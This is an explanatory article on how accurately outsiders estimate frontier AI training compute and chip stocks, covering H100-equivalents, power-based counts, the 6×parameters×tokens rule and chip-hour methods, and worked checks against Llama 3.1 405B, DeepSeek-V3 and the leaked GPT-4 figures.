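# How accurate are open-source estimates of frontier AI training compute and chip stocks?

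## What do outsiders estimate, and what can an estimate be checked against?

Training a large AI model uses thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. The companies that train the leading models seldom publish how much computation a model took or how many chips they own, so outside researchers estimate both figures from technical papers, company accounts, building permits, satellite images, court documents and leaks. These estimates are "open-source" in the sense used by intelligence analysts, meaning that the evidence is public. Officials and journalists cite them in disputes over export controls on chips, and some proposals for an AI treaty would set limits in the same units. Occasionally a company, a prosecutor or an insider releases a number that outsiders had already tried to estimate, and the outsiders can then check their estimate against it.

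Four organizations appear often in this field, and three of them have received funding from the same foundation, Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute founded in 2021, keeps free public databases of AI models, chips and data centers. It is funded mainly by grants, the largest of which was $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026. Epoch AI's *Funders* also lists work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, and discloses that the institute invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks. SemiAnalysis is a commercial research firm with a newsletter, a consulting business and data models for institutional clients. One of these models tracks AI chip shipments for more than 60 customers. CNAS, the Center for a New American Security, is a Washington think tank whose largest donors in the year to September 2023 included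 Northrop Grumman, the US Defense Department and Open Philanthropy. ChinaTalk, part think tank and part media outlet, has subscribers, advertisers and corporate sponsors, and has taken grants from Coefficient Giving and the AI developer Anthropic.

### One run, its chips and the whole stock

A claim that a company has "ten times the compute" of a rival can refer to any of three quantities. The first is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations in one model's final training run. The second is the set of chips used for that run, usually a cluster in one place. The third is the chip stock, which is all the chips a company or country holds, including chips used to answer users' questions or run experiments and chips that don't have power yet.

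The unit of training compute is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Totals are written in scientific notation, so 5e26 means a 5 followed by 26 zeros. The count depends on conventions. Epoch AI counts a combined multiply-and-add as two FLOP, to match how chipmakers report speed, and counts low-precision and high-precision operations equally. It records fine-tuning, the later and usually smaller rounds of training, separately.

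Estimating FLOP from chips also requires the utilization, which is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful training arithmetic. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another, and Epoch AI puts typical utilization in large runs at 30 to 50%.

The size of a chip stock limits what its owner could train, but it isn't enough to work out the size of an actual run. Epoch AI lists Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest known training run, at about 5e26 FLOP. It estimates that the data center Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Its worldwide count in January 2026 was equivalent to more than 15 million H100s, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). At 40% utilization and 8-bit precision,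 New Carlisle could repeat the Grok 4 run in about ten days, and the world's stock could do it in about twelve hours.

Many developers rent compute, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* treats the compute a developer uses and the compute it owns as separate quantities. Epoch AI estimates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, while OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the heaviest users, lease much of theirs from such firms. Countries can also use compute they don't own. Schneider, in *ChinaTalk*, put two-fifths of China's AI compute down to the "cloud loophole", which is the renting of chips that export rules would otherwise keep out of reach. A count of chips inside China would miss whatever part of that compute is located abroad.

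### Nvidia's chips and the H100-equivalent

Most of these chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which perform many simple calculations at once and suit AI as well as video games. Nvidia is the largest seller. Its A100 was the standard AI chip until late 2022. The Hopper generation followed, with the H100 and then the H200. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), describes the H200 as essentially an H100 with more memory. The next generation, Blackwell, includes the B200 and B300.

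US export rules bar Nvidia from selling its best chips to China without a license, so the company made slower versions that complied with the rules at the time. The A800 and H800 were variants of the A100 and H100, respectively. According to Epoch AI's timeline, both went on sale in late 2022, and the US banned them in October 2023. The H20, a Hopper chip that was downgraded much further, shipped from February 2024 until another ban in April 2025.

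These chips differ so much in speed that a simple count of them would be misleading, so estimators convert them into H100-equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI divides a chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of an H100, which is 1.979e15 FLOP per second. Arithmetic with 8-bit numbers is faster but less exact than arithmetic with longer numbers, and to Epoch AI's knowledge most frontier training runs now use it. Nvidia's data sheet lists the H100 at 3.958e15 operations per second, which assumes sparsity, a mode in which the chip skips multiplications by zero. Training does not normally use sparsity, so estimators have to halve the listed figure.

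| Chip | First shipped | Peak 8-bit speed without sparsity (trillion FLOP per second) | H100e per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | June 2020 | none (312 at 16-bit) | about 0.3 |
| H100 | late 2022 | 1,979 | 1 |
| H200 | 2024 | 1,979 | 1 |
| H20 | February 2024 | 296 | 0.15 |
| B200 | late 2024 | 4,500 | about 2.3 |
| B300 | mid-2025 | 4,500 | about 2.3 |

The A100 cannot do 8-bit floating-point arithmetic, so its value comes from the 16-bit speeds in *Hardware Assumptions and Units*, which are 312 for the A100 and 989 for the H100. The Blackwell values come from Nvidia's figures for eight-GPU servers. Each GPU in the large GB200 and GB300 systems runs about 10% faster, which brings it to roughly 2.5 H100e.

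Chip counts can misrepresent computing power because some chips are much faster than others. Tom's Hardware lists the H100 at 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations per second, 6.69 times the H20's 296 trillion. Analysts cited by Reuters in February 2025 thought that Nvidia had shipped about one million H20s during 2024. That many H20s provide about 150,000 H100e, the same as about 66,000 B200s. The distortion is smaller at xAI's Colossus site, which according to IFP had 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 GB200 chips in June 2025. Hopper chips (the H100s and H200s) made up 87% of that count and a little over 70% of the computing power.

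H100e measures arithmetic speed, which usually limits training, but running a finished model for users (inference) depends more on how fast a chip can fetch data from memory. The H20 has more memory than an H100 and moves data faster, and SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* put it more than 20% ahead of the H100 at running language models. A million H20s therefore provide a lot of inference capacity but only modest training capacity. An H100e figure also means little unless it comes with the number format used. The B300 would count as only about a tenth of an H100 on 8-bit integers, yet it runs three times as fast on 4-bit numbers as on 8-bit floating-point numbers.

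### Two meanings of a megawatt

Many estimates of chip stocks start from electricity, because satellite images show cooling equipment and substations but not chips. A data center's IT power is what its servers and network equipment draw, while its facility power also includes cooling, lighting and losses in the electrical supply. Epoch AI assumes that peak facility power is 1.2 times IT power at companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 times elsewhere, unless it has better evidence for a site.

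IT power also includes overhead beyond the chips themselves. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, but a server with eight of them draws 10.2 kilowatts, and network equipment and other machines add about 14%. Each H100 therefore accounts for about 1,450 watts of IT power. At the 1.4 ratio of total power to IT power, a 1,000-megawatt site full of H100s holds about 490,000 of them. Dividing 1,000 megawatts by 700 watts would give 1.4 million, nearly three times too many.

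### What an estimate can be checked against

The number on the other side of the comparison, the reference value, can be good or bad in its own right. A rough ranking follows from what a false figure would cost the person who gives it, and from how close that person stands to the facts:

1. Securities filings. Company officers sign them, and regulators and investors can take the company to court over a false statement.
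2. Technical reports in which developers describe how they trained a model. The engineers know the number, though no auditor checks it.
3. Court documents. Prosecutors and litigants work from seized or subpoenaed records, but an indictment is still an allegation, and it covers only the shipments in that one case.
4. Company announcements. The company picks the unit, the date and the moment to speak.
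5. Executives' remarks in interviews, on stage or on social media. Speakers round their numbers and use words loosely.
6. Leaks. Readers often cannot tell who measured what, or whether the figure was a result or a plan.

The best sources rarely contain the number an estimator wants. For example, Nvidia's accounts report $102.3 billion in revenue from its AI computing products in the fiscal year to January 2025, but they don't give a chip count. Converting that revenue into a number of chips requires an estimate.

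Figures lower in the ranking bear more directly on the question but need more interpretation. In its earnings release of 5 February 2026, Amazon reported that 1.4 million of its own Trainium2 chips had "landed". Epoch AI had to interpret this figure before using it, because Amazon's executives said "over" 1.4 million on the call with investors, "landed" could mean delivered or already running, and the count seemed to describe early February rather than the end of December. Epoch AI kept 1.4 million as its central value and suggested a margin of around 10%. An executive's remark can be more ambiguous still. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said the company had shipped 6 million Blackwell GPUs through October 2025. Epoch AI takes this to mean 3 million, because each Blackwell GPU contains two dies (pieces of silicon) and Huang was counting dies.

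### Scoring an estimate

The simplest score is the factor error, which is the larger of the estimate and the reference value divided by the smaller. An estimate of half or double the true figure therefore scores 2. For example, in early January 2026 Epoch AI published an estimate of 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, inferred from two large Amazon sites and assumptions about their share of the total. Amazon gave a figure of 1.4 million a month later, so the factor error was 1.8.

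Most estimators also give an interval, which can be checked by whether it contains the reference value. The result has to be judged against the interval's width. Epoch AI grades its entries for AI models by how far the true value might be from the recorded one, with 90% confidence: a factor of 3 for "confident", 10 for "likely" and 31 for "speculative". It grades OpenAI's GPT-4 as speculative. The top of that range is almost a thousand times the bottom, so a reference value inside it is almost no evidence of accuracy. A single result proves little at any width, because even well-judged 90% intervals should miss one time in ten.

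Only Epoch AI's January estimate for Trainium2 counts as a test, because Epoch AI already knew Amazon's number when it published the current version of its model. The current version gives 1.9 million chips, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 2.7 million. That interval contains Amazon's number, and the new estimate reduces the factor error to about 1.4.

The same caution applies to Epoch AI's method for estimating a data center's power from its cooling equipment. Epoch AI reports near-perfect results in the two cases where it obtained the true cooling capacity. Where it had some other reference value, the predictions fell between 77% and 118% of that value, and it expects 80% of its IT power estimates to lie within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. The errors were larger until Epoch AI tuned the model on the same reference data, some of which were themselves estimates from chip counts. The figures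 therefore describe the fit to sites Epoch AI had already studied, and errors at new sites could well be larger.

### Circular confirmation

An estimate based on a leak cannot be confirmed by the same leak. Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4, the best-known number in the field, is based on second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of the training run. Comparing the figure with those reports checks only the multiplication, not whether the reports are accurate.

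Circularity is harder to spot when an estimate depends only partly on the figure it is checked against. Epoch AI's model of Nvidia's sales calculates chip numbers by dividing revenue by average prices. Huang's public figures for Hopper, 4 million chips for $100 billion, imply a price of $25,000. At that price, Epoch AI's own revenue estimate would yield about 5 million chips. Epoch AI raised its price assumptions for 2024 and 2025, partly because of Huang's count, and the model then produced 4.3 million chips. This is close to Huang's 4 million partly because his count influenced the price assumptions.

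Estimators also use one another's figures. Epoch AI relies on SemiAnalysis for chip prices and for the growth of Anthropic's Trainium capacity during 2025, so similar totals from the two organizations may rest partly on the same evidence. Epoch AI guards against a few cases of circular reasoning in its own work. It sometimes infers a model's training compute from its test scores, and it advises excluding those estimates from studies of how compute affects test scores. It also uses its database of chip owners to estimate which chips a data center contains, but only the parts of that database that don't depend on its data-center research. Its figure for the chips xAI owns comes from that research, so a match between the two databases on xAI is not evidence that either is right.

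## How is a model's training compute calculated from outside, and how accurate is the arithmetic?

Outsiders can estimate training compute in four ways. They can count the operations needed to train a model of a given size, count the chips and the hours they ran, work back from the developer's spending, or compare the model's test scores with those of models whose compute is already known. The formulas are short, and most of the error comes from the numbers that go into them. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, are useful for checking the methods because their developers published enough to calculate compute in two ways. Both models date from 2024, and Grok 4 took about 13 times as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B, which used more than DeepSeek-V3.

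### Counting the operations

A language model consists mostly of parameters, numbers that training adjusts. It processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, the model multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the result to a running total, so one forward pass takes about 2 FLOP per parameter. Training then needs a backward pass to work out how each parameter should change. As Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains, this costs about twice as much as the forward pass, because every layer needs two calculations of roughly the same size as the forward one. One finds how the error depends on the layer's parameters and the other how it depends on the layer's inputs. That makes 2 + 4 = 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

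training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Updating the parameters takes some arithmetic too, but developers do it only once per batch of tokens. A batch for Llama 3.1 405B held 16 million tokens, so the update adds a negligible amount of arithmetic.

The word "active" is there because many recent models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. Epoch AI's *Estimation* therefore counts only the experts that a token uses. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token, so using the total would overstate its compute by a factor of 18.

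For Llama 3.1 405B, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives 405 billion parameters, all of them active, and 15.6 trillion training tokens. The estimate is therefore 6 × 4.05e11 × 1.56e13 = 3.79e25 FLOP, and Meta's stated figure is 3.8e25. Meta probably used the same formula, so this agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than a match with an independent measurement would be.

A detailed count of the model's operations is a better test. The rule of 6 leaves out part of attention, in which the model compares each token with others in the same stretch of text. The longer the stretch, the more arithmetic these comparisons take per token. Llama 3.1 405B has 126 layers, each 16,384 numbers wide, and Meta did most of the training on stretches of 8,192 tokens. For these dimensions, Epoch AI's formula for an attention layer adds about 8% to the rule's total. Nvidia lists 2.17e16 FLOP per 8,192-token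 stretch for this model, which is 9% above the rule and would make the whole run 4.1e25 FLOP. Meta later continued the training on stretches 16 times as long. At that length, Epoch's formula implies that the comparisons would take more arithmetic than everything else in the model, so the rule is inaccurate for long-context training.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens. At 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, that makes 3.29e24 FLOP. DeepSeek did not state a total, but its engineers later published a count of 250 billion FLOP per token in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025). The 6-FLOP rule gives 222 billion. Over 14.8 trillion tokens, the engineers' count comes to 3.7e24 FLOP, 13% more than the rule's estimate.

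The same paper's counts for three other models are 23% above the rule for DeepSeek-V2, 1% above it for Llama 3.1 405B and 9% below it for Alibaba's Qwen-72B. Attention can only add operations, so the low figure for Qwen must come from a difference in what the engineers counted. Even for Llama 3.1 405B, Nvidia's count is 8% higher than DeepSeek's, partly because DeepSeek assumed stretches of text half as long. No one can therefore claim an error much below 10 or 20%, because people who know the model's design disagree by that much.

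The number of training tokens is the least certain input. Anyone can download Llama 3.1 405B or DeepSeek-V3 and count the parameters, but the finished model doesn't show how much text it was trained on, so outsiders have to rely on the developer's figure. Developers may also train on the same data several times, and each pass adds to the token count. For closed models such as OpenAI's or Anthropic's, outsiders usually have neither the parameter count nor the token count.

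### Counting the chip-hours

If an outsider knows the hardware, the calculation is:

training compute ≈ chip-hours × 3,600 × peak speed per second × utilization

Epoch AI prefers to count operations because the hardware method usually requires a guess at utilization. For Llama 3.1 405B, no guess is needed because Meta published its utilization. The model card on Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* page gives 30.84 million H100-hours for the 405B model. (Using the card's total of 39.3 million for all three sizes of Llama 3.1 would inflate the estimate by 27%.) At the H100's 16-bit peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second, 30.84 million hours would produce 1.1e26 FLOP. Meta reports a utilization of 38 to 43% of that peak, depending on the stage of training, and 41% for the main setup with 16,384 GPUs. Multiplying by 41% gives 4.5e25 FLOP, which is 18% above Meta's stated compute.

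Interruptions probably explain part of this gap. Utilization measures how fast the chips work while training is running, but the chip-hours may include time when training was stopped. Meta counted 466 interruptions in 54 days and reports that useful training took up more than 90% of the elapsed time. At exactly 90%, the estimate falls to 4.05e25. The rest of the gap may come from how Meta defined utilization. If Meta included attention, the estimate should be compared with a figure closer to Nvidia's 4.1e25 than to 3.8e25, and the two methods agree almost exactly.

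An outsider without Meta's utilization figure would have used the usual 30 to 50% and arrived at 3.3e25 to 5.5e25 FLOP. That range is acceptable for most purposes, but it depends on Meta's run being typical. Utilization is the least certain input of this method, and there is little data on it. Epoch AI's study of what drives the growth of training compute had utilization estimates for only 22 models. The estimates in an older Epoch AI collection range from about 25% for OpenAI's GPT-3 to 56.5% for Google's LaMDA.

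The peak speed can be uncertain too, because it depends on the number format, which developers don't always publish. An outsider who wrongly assumed 8-bit training for Llama 3.1 405B would have doubled the estimate to 9e25 FLOP. For OpenAI's 2020 model ImageGPT, the announcement gave only "roughly 2500 V100-days" (the V100 is an earlier Nvidia chip). To reach its estimate of 8.1e21 FLOP, Epoch AI assumed 30% utilization and 16-bit arithmetic, reasoning that a large company would have used that format.

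### DeepSeek-V3 and 8-bit training

DeepSeek published unusually precise hardware figures for V3, which it trained on 2,048 H800s for 2.788 million chip-hours. Of these, 2.664 million went into pre-training, the main stage, when the model processed the 14.8 trillion tokens. Another 119,000 went into extending the length of text the model can handle, and 5,000 into fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Only the pre-training hours correspond to the 14.8 trillion tokens, though using the total would add only 5% to the chip-hours. With all 2,048 chips running, pre-training took about 54 days.

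Outsiders have to guess the peak speed of DeepSeek's H800 chips. Nvidia sold the H800 in a faster version called SXM5 and a slower one that plugs into a standard PCIe slot. The Next Platform's *How Did DeepSeek Train Its AI Model On A Lot Less* assumed the SXM5 version, which is as fast as an H100 for AI arithmetic. Epoch AI assumed the PCIe version, with an 8-bit speed of 1,500 trillion FLOP per second. It is also unclear which number format's peak speed to use, because DeepSeek did part of the arithmetic in 8-bit and the rest at higher precision.

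The table uses DeepSeek's own count per token, multiplied by the number of tokens, as the reference value for V3.

| Model | Method and assumptions | Estimate (FLOP) | Reference value | Factor error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 × parameters × tokens | 3.8e25 | 3.8e25 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | chip-hours, 16-bit peak, 41% utilization | 4.5e25 | 3.8e25 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6 × active parameters × tokens | 3.3e24 | 3.7e24 | 1.1 |
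| DeepSeek-V3 | chip-hours, 16-bit peak (SXM5), 40% | 3.8e24 | 3.7e24 | 1.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | chip-hours, 8-bit peak (PCIe), 40% | 5.8e24 | 3.7e24 | 1.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | chip-hours, 8-bit peak (SXM5), 40% | 7.6e24 | 3.7e24 | 2.1 |

The best hardware estimate for DeepSeek-V3 treats its training as 16-bit, although DeepSeek did part of it in 8-bit. *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, a post in the newsletter Interconnects, helps explain why by pointing out that partial 8-bit training less than doubles the speed. The H800 also has slower links to other chips than the H100, so it is idle more often. The usual utilization range of 30 to 50% comes largely from 16-bit runs and is too high when applied to the 8-bit peak speed. Epoch AI calculated an implied utilization of about 23% for V3, assuming PCIe chips. In a later study of spending at the Chinese developers MiniMax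 and Z.ai, it assumed 15 to 35%. With SXM5 chips and the 8-bit peak, that range would put V3's training compute between 2.8e24 and 6.6e24 FLOP.

DeepSeek's reported GPU-hours are plausible for the amount of text it reports. The rule of 6 implies that each of its H800s averaged about 340 trillion useful FLOP per second over pre-training, about the same as each of Meta's H100s. If DeepSeek had understated only the hours, its chips would look implausibly fast. This check would not detect a developer understating hours and tokens by the same proportion.

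Data from a 2026 model suggest that low utilization isn't peculiar to DeepSeek. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, gives 23.4 billion active parameters (out of 501.3 billion) and 23.8 trillion training tokens. The rule of 6 makes that 3.3e24 FLOP, almost the same as for DeepSeek-V3. Reflection uses the same rule and estimates the attention compute that the rule omits at about 2%. Its utilization on B300 chips was 21% in steady running and 18% averaged over the run. An outsider who knew Reflection's chip-hours but assumed 40% utilization would have overestimated Beam's pre-training compute by a factor of 2.2. These figures exclude the reinforcement learning that followed, for which Reflection used 10,500 GB300 chips over four weeks.

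### Working back from spending

Sometimes only the cost of training is known. Dividing it by the price of a chip-hour gives the number of chip-hours, and the rest of the calculation is the same as before. At $2 per H100-hour and 35% of peak 16-bit performance, a million dollars pays for about 6e23 FLOP. Epoch AI used this method to estimate that Mistral Large took 1.1e25 FLOP to train, based on a known training cost and the prices of Scaleway, a company that rents out GPUs.

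This method has the same uncertainty about utilization, and the price of computing is also uncertain, since a company that owns its chips may pay much less per hour than one that rents them. Usually the larger uncertainty is what the money bought. When a developer mentions the cost of a model, the figure may cover only the final run, or it may include failed runs, experiments and salaries. Remarks about money also tend to be vague. Anthropic's comments suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, from which Epoch AI derived a ninefold range of 1.1e25 to 1.0e26 FLOP.

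DeepSeek's widely quoted $5.576 million for V3 adds no information about training compute beyond the chip-hours, because DeepSeek calculated it by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed price of $2 each. The Next Platform did not know whether $2 was the going price in China. The figure also excludes DeepSeek's earlier research and experiments, so it isn't the full cost of developing the model.

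### Inferring compute from test scores

For many closed models, outsiders don't know the parameter count, the chip-hours or anything useful about the training cost. They can still estimate compute from the model's scores on public tests, because models trained with more compute tend to score higher. Epoch AI estimated Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024, at 1.6e25 FLOP this way. For each of several tests, it fitted an S-shaped curve of score against compute, using models whose compute was known. It then found the compute that matched Claude 3 Opus's score on each curve and took the median. It used the same method for Gemini 1.5 Pro (1.6e25 FLOP) and GPT-4o (3.8e25 FLOP).

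A small difference in scores corresponds to a large difference in compute. *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain, 2025) found that scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of hard science questions, rise by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute above 1e24 FLOP. At that rate, doubling compute adds less than 4 points. Better training data or a lucky set of questions could easily add as much. Taking the median over many tests reduces the effect of luck, but it doesn't correct for an advantage that shows up on all of them.

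Epoch AI tested the method on models with known compute. It left a model out, fitted the curves to the others, and estimated the missing model's compute from its scores. In one version, it left out the whole Llama 3 family.

| Model left out | True compute (FLOP) | Estimate from scores | Factor error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0e24 | 4.6e24 | 4.6 |
| Qwen-2 | 3.0e24 | 3.4e24 | 1.1 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 7.9e24 | 1.5e25 | 1.9 |
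| Llama 3 405B | 3.8e25 | 2.6e25 | 1.5 |
| Llama 3 family: smallest | 7.2e23 | 3.5e23 | 2.1 |
| Llama 3 family: middle | 6.3e24 | 2.0e25 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3 family: largest | 3.8e25 | 4.6e25 | 1.2 |

The average factor error was 2.2, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.0. The test was small, with seven results from six models, and only one of the models is above 1e25, where Claude 3 Opus and the other closed models are thought to be. If the upper error of 5 applies to Claude 3 Opus, its true compute could be anywhere from 3e24 to 8e25. Anthropic hasn't published enough for a direct calculation, so nobody can check the estimate directly.

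Five of the seven estimates in the test were too high, and there is good reason to expect errors in that direction for newer models, because developers keep finding ways to get better results from the same compute. Llama 3 70B took about twice as much compute as DeepSeek-V3 but does much worse on tests. Epoch AI attributed the difference to improvements in V3's design that the Llama model lacked, though some people concluded that DeepSeek's figures must be false. An estimate of V3's compute based on how its scores compared with Llama 3 70B's would have been too high by a factor of about 2 or more.

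Epoch AI tried to limit this problem by fitting its curves only to models at least as efficient as the Llama 3 family. It still did not use the method for Gemini 2.0 Pro, because the model was newer than the others and the estimate would probably have been too high. It also excluded reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which use much of their compute while answering, so their scores may relate differently to training compute. The method therefore works best for models released around the same time as Llama 3, which are now old.

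### How Epoch AI grades its estimates

Epoch AI grades its estimates as "confident" (allowing an error of up to a factor of 3), "likely" (a factor of 10) or "speculative" (a factor of 31), depending on how many assumptions they need. A figure is "confident" if the developer reported it directly or Epoch AI calculated it from fully published inputs. A missing utilization figure alone doesn't lower the grade, because Epoch AI expects the true value to be between 30 and 50%. Further gaps lower it to "likely". Epoch AI's example is MedBERT, a medical language model trained for a week on one V100. Its developers did not report the number format, which could change the compute estimate by a factor of 4. "Speculative" is mainly for estimates, such as GPT-4's, that rely on plausible ranges for the hardware and training time. The grade applies to the least certain of three entries (compute, parameters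 and amount of data), so a model with well-established compute can still have a low grade.

The factor of 3 allowed for "confident" estimates is wider than the calibration cases require. The worst estimate for Llama 3.1 405B or DeepSeek-V3 in the comparison above was off by a factor of 2.1, because it paired a 16-bit utilization with an 8-bit peak. The reasoning behind the grade is weaker than the grade itself. DeepSeek-V3 (measured against its 8-bit peak) and Beam both fell below 30% utilization, and if a run had 10% utilization, an estimate that assumed 40% would be off by a factor of 4. Estimates from test scores belong under "likely" because their errors reached a factor of 4.6 in Epoch AI's own test.

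Epoch AI lists 33 models above 1e25 FLOP and labels each compute estimate "high-precision", "low-precision" or "speculative". The estimate for Llama 3.1 405B is labeled high-precision, and the one for Claude 3 Opus low-precision. The estimate for xAI's Grok-3, 4.6e26 FLOP, is also labeled high-precision, although it relies on the training time, the available hardware and statements from xAI and Musk. It would be too high if reports of unusually low utilization at xAI are correct and apply to that run.

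## How accurate were the estimates of GPT-4's training compute?

When OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, it declined to give the details that these methods need, including the model's size, hardware, training compute and data, citing competition and safety (*GPT-4 Technical Report*, 2023). Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1e25 FLOP has since become the usual figure. There is no reference value for GPT-4, so we can only compare earlier estimates with Epoch AI's, which could also be wrong.

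### Estimates before the leak

The best-known early figure for GPT-4's size, about 100 trillion parameters, was false. Andrew Feldman, the head of the chip company Cerebras, gave that figure to a reporter in 2021, and by early 2023 a chart showing it had spread widely on social media. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, dismissed it in an interview in January 2023. It was about 56 times the 1.8 trillion parameters in the later leak. A parameter count alone also isn't enough to estimate training compute, which depends on the number of training tokens and the share of the parameters that each token uses.

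*GPT-4 Predictions*, a forum post from early 2023, estimated the compute directly. It assumed that OpenAI would use between 2,000 and 15,000 A100s for one to six months, with each chip doing 160 trillion useful FLOP per second. The median result was 5.6e24 FLOP, and the middle half of the results ran from 3.2e24 to 9.7e24. Epoch AI's figure is 3.7 times the median, and almost all of the error comes from the number of chips. The geometric midpoint of the assumed range was about 5,500 A100s, whereas the later leak gave 25,000. The post also assumed a somewhat too short run and somewhat too fast chips, but these two errors roughly canceled out.

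Readers of the post spotted the problem at the time. One pointed out that Microsoft had announced a supercomputer with 10,000 GPUs for OpenAI in May 2020, so a total above 15,000 was quite possible. Another cited a note in which the bank Morgan Stanley said OpenAI was training its next model on 25,000 GPUs and had used most of them for GPT-4. That commenter averaged 10,000 and 25,000 and suggested 17,500.

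Tamay (2022) opened the Metaculus forecasting question *How many FLOPS will be used to train GPT-4* more than a year before the model's release. The median forecast was 1.3e25 FLOP, with half of the probability between 4.9e24 and 2.9e25. The question resolved at 2.1e25 in October 2023, so the median was too low by a factor of 1.6. This is a good result for a forecast, but the question stayed open for three months after the leak, so some forecasters may have seen the leaked figures before they settled on a number. The resolution value also equals Epoch AI's estimate and didn't come from an OpenAI disclosure, so the forecasters' score depends on how accurate other outsiders' estimates were.

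After the release, some people tried to extract the answer from a chart in the technical report. OpenAI's engineers had trained much smaller models and used them to predict GPT-4's loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. They fitted a curve of the form

L(C) = aC^b + c

where L is the loss, C is the training compute, and a, b and c are constants. The models behind the curve used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and the prediction was accurate. But OpenAI plotted compute as a fraction of GPT-4's own, with GPT-4 at 1. Measuring C in a different unit changes only the constant a, so the curve fits equally well whether GPT-4 took 1e24 FLOP or 1e27. The chart would become informative only if someone learned the actual compute of one of the small models.

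*Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) got around this by using constants from the scaling laws OpenAI published in 2020. It estimated that GPT-4 had around 17 trillion parameters, which would have required about 28 trillion training tokens. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, that makes 2.9e27 FLOP, about 140 times Epoch AI's figure. The error probably came from the paper's stated assumption that a model's loss on computer code is comparable to its loss on ordinary language. OpenAI's chart measured loss on code, which is more repetitive and therefore easier to predict, so GPT-4's loss looked like that of a much larger model on prose. The paper also noted that 28 trillion tokens was about 60 times the text available when OpenAI trained GPT-3, which could have been taken as a warning.

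A cruder calculation was far more accurate. In a forum discussion after the release, one commenter took a figure of 25,000 A100s from a bank's research note, guessed that training lasted 90 days at 50% utilization, and arrived at about 3e25 FLOP.

| Estimate | Basis | FLOP | Compared with 2.1e25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GPT-4 Predictions* | assumed chips, months and speed | 5.6e24 | 3.7 times too low |
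| Metaculus median | forecasts, some possibly made after the leak | 1.3e25 | 1.6 times too low |
| Forum comment | chips from a bank's note, guessed time and utilization | 2.9e25 | 1.4 times too high |
| *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* | OpenAI's loss chart and older scaling laws | 2.9e27 | about 140 times too high |

The three estimates that started from hardware or forecasters' judgment were all within a factor of 4, but the one that relied on theory about model performance was off by a factor of about 100.

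### The July 2023 leak

On 10 July 2023, Patel and Wong (2023) published *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE* on SemiAnalysis, reporting what they had learned about GPT-4 from "many sources". Only subscribers could read the details, but The Decoder (2023) reported that the contents had leaked on Twitter and on a text-sharing site. The person who posted the Twitter thread later deleted it, but Thompson (2023) had copied it to his website, and most people who quote the leak quote some version of that thread.

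According to the thread, GPT-4 is a mixture of experts, so each token passes through only a few of its sub-networks (the experts). It reportedly has 16 experts of about 111 billion parameters each, plus about 55 billion parameters that every token uses, for a total of about 1.8 trillion. Each token passes through two experts, so it uses about 280 billion parameters.

The thread put the training data at about 13 trillion tokens, counting repeated text each time the model saw it. For the hardware, it gave about 25,000 A100s running for 90 to 100 days at a utilization of 32 to 36%. Both of the standard calculations are therefore possible. The first counts operations:

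6 × 2.8e11 active parameters × 1.3e13 tokens ≈ 2.2e25 FLOP

The second uses the hardware, with the middle of each range and the A100's 16-bit peak of 312 trillion FLOP per second:

25,000 chips × 95 days × 86,400 seconds × 3.12e14 × 0.34 ≈ 2.2e25 FLOP

The thread's total was 2.15e25 FLOP, and Epoch AI's estimate is 2.1e25. Someone who overlooked the mixture of experts and used all 1.8 trillion parameters would get 1.4e26, more than six times as much. According to the thread, GPT-4 was also trained on another 2 trillion tokens of images and text after the main run, and counting these would add about 15%.

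### Why the agreement proves little

The four figures all fall between 2.1e25 and 2.2e25 FLOP, but their agreement is not strong confirmation because both calculations rely on the same article. It supplied the parameter count, token count, chip count, training duration and utilization. If its sources were wrong about GPT-4, both calculations would be wrong.

The article's two calculations may not be independent. In either 100 days at 32% utilization or 90 days at 36%, 25,000 A100s would perform about 2.2e25 FLOP. This is what one would expect if somebody had taken the FLOP total from the parameters and tokens, divided it by the chips' peak output over the run, and reported the result as the utilization. That would be a sensible way to find the utilization, and developers do it themselves, but it would guarantee that the hardware calculation agreed with the count of operations.

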